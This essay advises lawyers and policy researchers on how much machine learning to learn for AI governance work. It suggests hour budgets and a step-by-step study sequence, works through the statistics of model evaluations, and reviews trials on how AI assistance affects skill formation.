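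Mittelsteadt's main example is a task force that Congress asked to study a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. The project arose from a worry that high costs and scarce computing power would keep everyone outside the big technology companies from innovating. That worry is mostly economic, but Congress required the task force's twelve leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page report has detailed plans for running the resource but, Mittelsteadt says, only two paragraphs on the problem it was meant to solve. He adds that market research finds computing costs are usually not a substantial barrier to entry. That depends on whether the newcomer wants to adapt an existing model or train a leading one. The task force should still have examined the question, and an economist would have been more likely to insist on it.

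Mittelsteadt's argument about who leads doesn't imply that economists should avoid ML. He says that most governing bodies have too little technical capacity, and he supports AI training for federal managers. An economist who can't follow a technical claim has to defer to whoever makes it, so some ML literacy reduces the deference he criticises. His warning applies more strongly to long technical study. A researcher who spends a year among engineers may start to see every problem as an engineering problem, and could have used that year to become good at economics or law.

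*Tech policy is only frustrating 90% of the time* (2024), by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, defends politicians who lack technical knowledge. It points out that politicians delegate the details of legislation to staff, many of them experts, and that agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission employ technologists, though too few. Governments already make health and nuclear policy this way. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that policy concerns technology's effects on people, so existing law can often deal with new cases. For example, the commission has used its existing powers against AI companies that made deceptive claims.

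Politicians can delegate technical questions because other people have the expertise. Those people are often researchers, whom staff and agencies ask for help, so the delegation argument mostly doesn't excuse researchers from learning ML. It does support dividing the work within a team, where a lawyer can rely on a technical co-author as a senator relies on staff. The argument about effects on people applies more directly to researchers. Someone studying discrimination in hiring software probably needs to learn anti-discrimination law first, and enough ML to understand how a company tested the software.

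Kapoor and Narayanan do think policymakers benefit from some teaching, since they announced sessions on the core concepts of AI for about 18 people from Congress and federal agencies. They also describe a case where drafters needed more technical precision. With colleagues at Stanford and MIT, they checked six government proposals and codes against 100 kinds of information that AI companies could publish. Together, the six required 43 of the 100. But the requirements could be vague about how developers should report numbers or evaluation results, so a company could comply and tell the public very little. This supports the call in *Position* for technical researchers and policymakers to work together more closely, which doesn't require either group to learn the other's whole job.

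### Two ways to spend 100 hours

A lawyer who wants to draft rules on who pays when an AI system causes harm might have a general knowledge of liability law but no experience with insurance and no knowledge of ML. LawAI employs people for this kind of research. Its job notice *(Senior) Research Scholar* (2026) lists a legal background, deep knowledge of a relevant topic such as liability and insurance law, and excellent writing, but no ML requirement. Similarly, applicants for the US and EU tracks of LawAI's *Seasonal Fellowships* generally need formal legal training but no previous experience with AI law.

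Learning ML may therefore do little for the lawyer's application, but it could prevent a bad clause. Suppose the first draft makes a developer liable for harm caused by its model "unless another party has modified the model". Someone who knows how easy fine-tuning is will see that a customer can modify the model by training it on a few hundred example conversations, and that the developer then escapes liability even for harm unrelated to the change. The lawyer could rewrite the clause so that the developer escapes liability only if the modification caused the harm. But then somebody has to prove the cause, and the victim probably can't examine either version of the model. Knowing more ML would help only a little in deciding who should bear the burden of proof and whether an insurer would cover the risk.

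The lawyer could reasonably spend 25 hours on ML, 45 on liability and insurance law and 30 on drafting. The ML hours would cover the vocabulary, how companies train and release models, two or three system cards and regular use of several models, but not programming, which can wait. In the drafting hours, the lawyer would write the clause, ask a litigator and an ML engineer to find ways around it, and rewrite it. A lawyer who already specialises in liability and insurance should move most of the 45 hours to ML and learn to follow evaluation reports closely, because a court may have to decide what a developer's own tests should have revealed.

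A political scientist at a think tank might advise officials on whether companies' evaluations support their safety claims. Suppose a company reports that its model failed at a dangerous task in all 30 attempts. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the chance of 30 failures is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when p is about 0.095, so the model could still succeed almost one time in ten. Even at a success rate of 5%, a user who tries 50 times has a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of succeeding at least once. How much this matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success and whether failed attempts set the user back. The political scientist also needs to know how hard the testers tried, since a model may do better with other tools, more time or further training.

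This analyst should spend more of the time on ML, perhaps 20 hours on statistics and published evaluation reports and 45 on a small experiment. The experiment could use a public set of test questions and a model running on the analyst's own computer. Varying the prompt wording and the number of attempts would show the analyst how much they change the same model's score. The analyst should spend the remaining 35 hours finding out which agency can act on an evaluation, writing a two-page memo for an official there, and getting comments from somebody who has worked in government. An analyst who wants to design new evaluations will need much more than 100 hours, or a technical co-author.

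## How to learn it, step by step

A lawyer with 25 hours to learn ML can't finish a course meant for engineers, so what they study first matters. The sequence below is for someone with a background in law or social science. The hours are rough estimates, and they add up to 25 without the coding exercise.

| Step | Hours | What it gives the learner |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Use several AI systems on tasks one can judge | 5 | A sense of what current systems do well and badly |
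| Take a short conceptual course | 8 | The vocabulary, and how training works |
| Do one small coding exercise | 10–20 | Practice in checking what a program measures |
| Read papers and system cards | 10 to begin with | The ability to question a reported result |
| Have a specialist check a draft | 2 | Corrections, and a contact for next time |

Leonie, a German law student, took a much longer route and described it in about 2021 in *How to get technological knowledge on AI/ML (for non-tech people)*. Leonie had read articles on AI governance with a group in Berlin but barely understood terms like "neural networks" and was confused even by Σ, the sign for a sum. Leonie decided against a semester of computer science, because the early courses mostly teach general mathematics and hardware, and against Russell and Norvig's textbook, which has more than a thousand pages.

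Leonie began with a US Department of Defense guide for non-technical military staff and a series of blog posts called *Machine Learning for Humans*, then spent about a month each on Python, statistics and Andrew Ng's ML course. Leonie didn't study mathematics separately and had to stop only once, to learn some calculus with vectors and matrices.

Governance papers then became easier to follow, especially where they mentioned problems such as overfitting, when a model learns its training examples too closely and does badly on new ones. The statistics also made Leonie's other research more solid. Three months at 30 hours a week is nearly 400 hours, but Leonie guessed that a non-technical governance researcher could get most of the relevant knowledge from the two introductions and from governance papers themselves. This is one person's impression, and Leonie knew nobody who had taken another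 route, but it supports starting with short introductions and learning statistics before calculus.

### Using AI systems and learning how they work

Learners can start with ten tasks from their own work whose answers they can check, such as summarising a judgment they know well or finding a mistake they have planted in a contract. They should give the same tasks to current models from two or three companies, and write down beforehand whether they expect each model to succeed. If their predictions are no better on a second set of ten, they haven't yet learned much about where the models fail. (Ten is a small sample, so the reasons for the wrong predictions matter more than the count.)

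The usual mistake is to test a model on tasks one can't judge, since its wrong answers read as smoothly as its right ones. People may also test a weak system without knowing it. The programmer Simon Willison noted on his blog in 2026 that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model than many users would expect.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, made a video for general audiences, *How I use LLMs*, which suits people who learn best from examples. Those who want more structure could try the free 70-minute OpenAI course listed on Stanford University IT's *AI Foundations* page. The course takes learners through a task they do every week, but it is a vendor's course and covers only ChatGPT. People who have hardly followed AI could take BlueDot Impact's free two-hour course, *The Future of AI*, which covers what the technology can do and where it is heading.

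The next step is a conceptual course. BlueDot Impact offers a self-paced one, also called *AI Foundations*, for people with only high-school mathematics. It takes about two hours and covers how neural networks learn and how developers train and fine-tune language models. (A neural network, the kind of model behind today's AI systems, is made of many simple calculations in layers.) One of the course's stated takeaways, that a network "has its reward function optimised through gradient descent", is loosely worded. Training a language model on text reduces a measure of error called the loss, and rewards are used only in reinforcement learning.

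People who think in pictures may prefer 3Blue1Brown's visual series *Neural Networks*. Its 2017 chapters explain how a network learns to recognise handwritten digits, and its 2024 chapters cover language models. A policy reader can skip the chapter on backpropagation calculus. People who would rather read can use *Large Language Models explained briefly* (2024), by Sanderson and Sun, which is a text version of one short lesson. Karpathy's video *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT* runs for three and a half hours and covers the whole training process, according to the technical-talks site Conffab. It is probably the best choice for someone who will write about how developers build models.

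After the course a learner should be able to do a tiny piece of training by hand. Suppose a model has one parameter, w, and predicts that y = w × x. The only training example is x = 2 and y = 6, so the right value of w is 3. If w starts at 1, the model predicts 2 and the squared error is (2 − 6)² = 16. The slope of the error is

4 × (2w − 6) = −16

which means that raising w reduces the error. Gradient descent moves w in that direction by a small multiple of the slope, say 0.05, so w becomes 1.8 and the error falls to 5.76. Another step brings w to 2.28 and the error to about 2.1. A developer's program does this for billions of parameters at once.

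A less mathematical test is to explain to a colleague, without notes, how a developer builds a chatbot from a large body of text, and which steps a firm skips if it fine-tunes somebody else's model. Courses mostly fail because people watch the videos without stopping to work anything out, and assume that because they can follow an explanation, they could give it themselves.

### One small coding exercise

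AI now writes most routine code. Willison quotes Karpathy's June 2026 remark that working software "increasingly comes out on a tap". The main reason left for a policy researcher to learn to program is to be able to check what a program measures.

One good exercise uses an invented result in which model A completes 62 of 100 independent tasks and model B completes 55. The learner asks an AI model to write a program that simulates two models with the same true success rate, 58.5%, gives each of them 100 tasks, and repeats this 10,000 times. The scores will differ by 7 points or more in about 35% of the runs, even though the simulated models are equally good.

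The 95% margin on the difference, which is 1.96 times the standard error used earlier for the hacking tasks, leads to the same conclusion:

1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100 + 0.55 × 0.45/100) ≈ 0.14

or 14 percentage points. A is 7 points ahead, give or take 14, so the true difference could plausibly be anything from 7 points in B's favour to 21 in A's. Nobody should conclude from this test that A is better, or that the two are equal.

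This calculation treats the two sets of results as unrelated. If both models attempted the same 100 tasks, the task-by-task results are more informative than the totals. Suppose both models solved 54 of the tasks, A alone solved 8 and B alone solved 1. The scores are still 62 and 55, but equally good models would produce a split as uneven as 8 to 1 only about 4% of the time. If both solved 50, A alone 12 and B alone 5, a split that uneven would occur about 14% of the time. A reader who sees only the two percentages can't tell these cases apart, so it is worth asking the developer for the results on each task.

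To test whether the exercise worked, learners can close the AI model, predict what will happen with 1,000 tasks instead of 100, and then run the program. A gap of 7 points should appear in only about two runs in a thousand. Learners should also be able to explain what each line of the program does. The exercise usually fails when someone accepts the first plausible output. A program that accidentally used the same random numbers for both models would show no gaps, and someone with no idea what to expect might believe that result.

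Learners who want to see training itself can run Karpathy's *microgpt.py* (2026), which has a version with explanations beside the code. The single file of about 200 lines trains and runs a tiny language model without extra software packages, as Julio explains in *Demystifying AI*. Suppose the training text is a list of town names in lower-case letters. There are 27 possible tokens, the 26 letters and a marker for the end of a name, so an untrained model gives each one a probability of about 1/27. The loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it starts at about ln 27, or 3.3. If the loss falls to 2.3, the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 10%, up from 4%.

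A policy researcher can stop there. Karpathy's longer course, *Zero to Hero*, teaches how to build neural networks in code, but it requires solid Python skills and suits people moving into technical governance. 80,000 Hours' *Want to upskill in technical AI safety?* (2025) lists 67 resources for the same group.

### Reading a paper, and whether AI help impairs learning

If AI writes the code, the learner may learn less. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested this in a randomised trial. Reading it is also good practice for policy readers, who need to find what the researchers tested, on which model and when, against what baseline, and how uncertain the result is.

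Shen and Tamkin recruited 52 programmers who had used Python for more than a year but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, and 26 of them could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The quiz tested whether they could understand and debug Trio code, but they didn't have to write any. They took it directly after the tasks, so it didn't measure what they would remember a month later.

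The assistant was a chat window running GPT-4o, which was already an old model when the paper appeared in January 2026. It could see the participant's code and write a full solution on request. Today's coding agents need less input from the user. Shen and Tamkin expect them to harm learning more, but did not test any in the trial.

The comparison group had the same instructions and could search the web. It had no teacher or experienced colleague, so we can't tell from the trial whether help from AI is worse for learning than help from a person.

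The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on average. The paper gives the effect size as 0.738, meaning the difference divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), so the standard deviation was about 5.6 points. With 26 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is

5.6 × √(1/26 + 1/26) ≈ 1.6

and the 95% margin is about 3.1 points. The true loss could therefore plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 7 points out of 27, or from 4% to 27% of the quiz. AI help probably did reduce learning here, but by an amount that could be trivial or very large. The AI group also finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be chance.

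Anthropic, where Tamkin works, published a plain-language summary of the trial that contains some mistakes. It gives average scores of 50% and 67% and says the AI group scored "17% lower". But the difference was 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Readers could also take "17% lower" as a relative difference, but a fall from 67 to 50 is 25% in relative terms. The summary also calls the participants mostly junior, although the paper's table shows that 29 of the 52 had been coding for at least seven years. None of this overturns the result, but a policy brief based only on the summary would repeat the mistakes.

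Quiz scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. The twelve participants who relied on it to write or fix their code averaged below 40%. Another twelve, who asked it to explain concepts or the code it had written, averaged 65% or more. But participants chose how to use it, so the more curious or capable ones may simply have asked more questions.

I think the trial only partly applies to policy researchers. They rarely need to master a programming library, and the participants had little reason to learn this one because they earned a flat fee and were told to work fast. The debugging result is probably the most relevant to a researcher who lets AI write the code, and the gap between the groups was largest on the debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin suggest that people without AI learned by running into more errors and fixing them. They had a median of three errors,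 compared with one for those with AI.

Another experiment is closer to what a lawyer does when reading about fine-tuning. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay. Students allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points (0.28 standard deviations) higher on a test taken without AI straight afterwards, and 3.9 points (0.21 standard deviations) higher a week later. If the students were split evenly into two groups, a simple comparison would have a margin of error of about 0.27 standard deviations, though adjusting for what students already knew can narrow it. Students who had AI write their essays got better marks at first, but they had no advantage a week later, when they wrote without it. Only 9% of the AI users did this, so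 the evidence on it is thin.

Other studies also suggest that what people ask for matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes trials with 1,222 participants in total, in which AI help improved people's immediate performance but made them perform worse once they no longer had it. This happened mainly to those who had asked for solutions rather than hints. Contractor and Reyes mention a study of patent lawyers in which an AI drafting assistant improved the later unaided work of senior lawyers but not of junior ones. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to learn from the drafts. A newcomer to ML is in the junior lawyers' position, and would do better to attempt an explanation first and then ask the AI model what is wrong with it.

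Learners can ask the same questions of developers' system cards as of papers, but one card may report dozens of tests, so they can read the summary and then one section close to their own field. They should check whether the company tested the version it released, whether the safeguards were on, how many attempts the model got, and whether the company compared it with an older model or with people. Companies post these cards on their websites, and the newest are the best to start with because current policy debates refer to them. BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, a free 30-hour course, offers guided reading on evaluations and weekly discussions. It is aimed at technical people, but BlueDot says its two-hour foundations course is enough preparation.

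Ten hours should be enough for two papers and parts of two cards. A good test is to write half a page on each paper before looking at the developer's or a journalist's summary, and then to find something important that the summary leaves out. Readers most often fail by reading only the abstract and the chart with the highest scores.

### Asking a specialist

A specialist can find mistakes that the writer doesn't know enough to suspect. It helps to send two or three pages and ask narrow questions, such as which sentences are false and how an engineer would get around the proposed rule. A current AI model can catch the simpler errors first, which saves the specialist's time.

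BlueDot Impact gives its course alumni a Slack workspace and a directory of one another, which may help those who know no engineers. Experts lead discussions and answer questions in its technical course. Its 25-hour course *AGI Strategy* is a gentler way to meet people in the field, and recent groups have included lawyers. That course covers risks and strategy, so it does not replace the steps above.

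Brundage warns that people often don't give feedback unless asked. He also repeats a saying about writing, that negative feedback usually has a point but the suggested fix is rarely right. The saying fits comments on a policy argument better than technical corrections. An engineer who says that a calculation uses the wrong number of parameters is probably right about the fix too, but the policy researcher may know more than the engineer about whether a rule would be unfair to start-ups.

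The check has worked if the specialist's corrections to the next draft no longer change its conclusion, only its wording. It usually fails because the writer asks only once the argument is finished and a deadline is near, or asks a specialist in the wrong field. An expert on chips, for example, may know little about fine-tuning.

### Keeping up afterwards

Following Brundage's old rule of three AI papers a week takes about 300 hours a year at two hours a paper, or seven and a half working weeks. A technical researcher might justify that much time, but a lawyer with other subjects to follow probably can't.

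A less time-consuming plan takes under 60 hours a year: read one paper a month properly (24 hours), spend half an hour a week on abstracts and newsletters (about 25 hours), and repeat the ten tasks from the first step on new models four times a year (8 hours). Repeating the tasks is especially useful because it shows changes in the researcher's own field that a general benchmark may miss. The plan will miss some papers, so it helps to ask an engineer now and then which ones mattered.

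Colleagues can also divide the reading. If three people each read one paper a month and explain it to the others, each hears about three papers in little more time than it takes to read one. BlueDot Impact lets workplace groups use its course materials, largely without asking permission, so they don't have to choose the readings themselves. Social media is a quick way to find new work, but Brundage cautions that it gives an unrepresentative picture of what people in AI policy are doing.

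Older resources are still useful for some purposes. 3Blue1Brown's 2017 lessons on gradient descent are still sound because the method has not changed. Mittelsteadt's *AI Policy Guide*, written for policymakers at two levels of detail, explains data, algorithms and chips clearly, but it was last updated in September 2024. A newcomer can still use it to learn what a chip does, but trying current models or reading their system cards is a better way to learn what those models can do.
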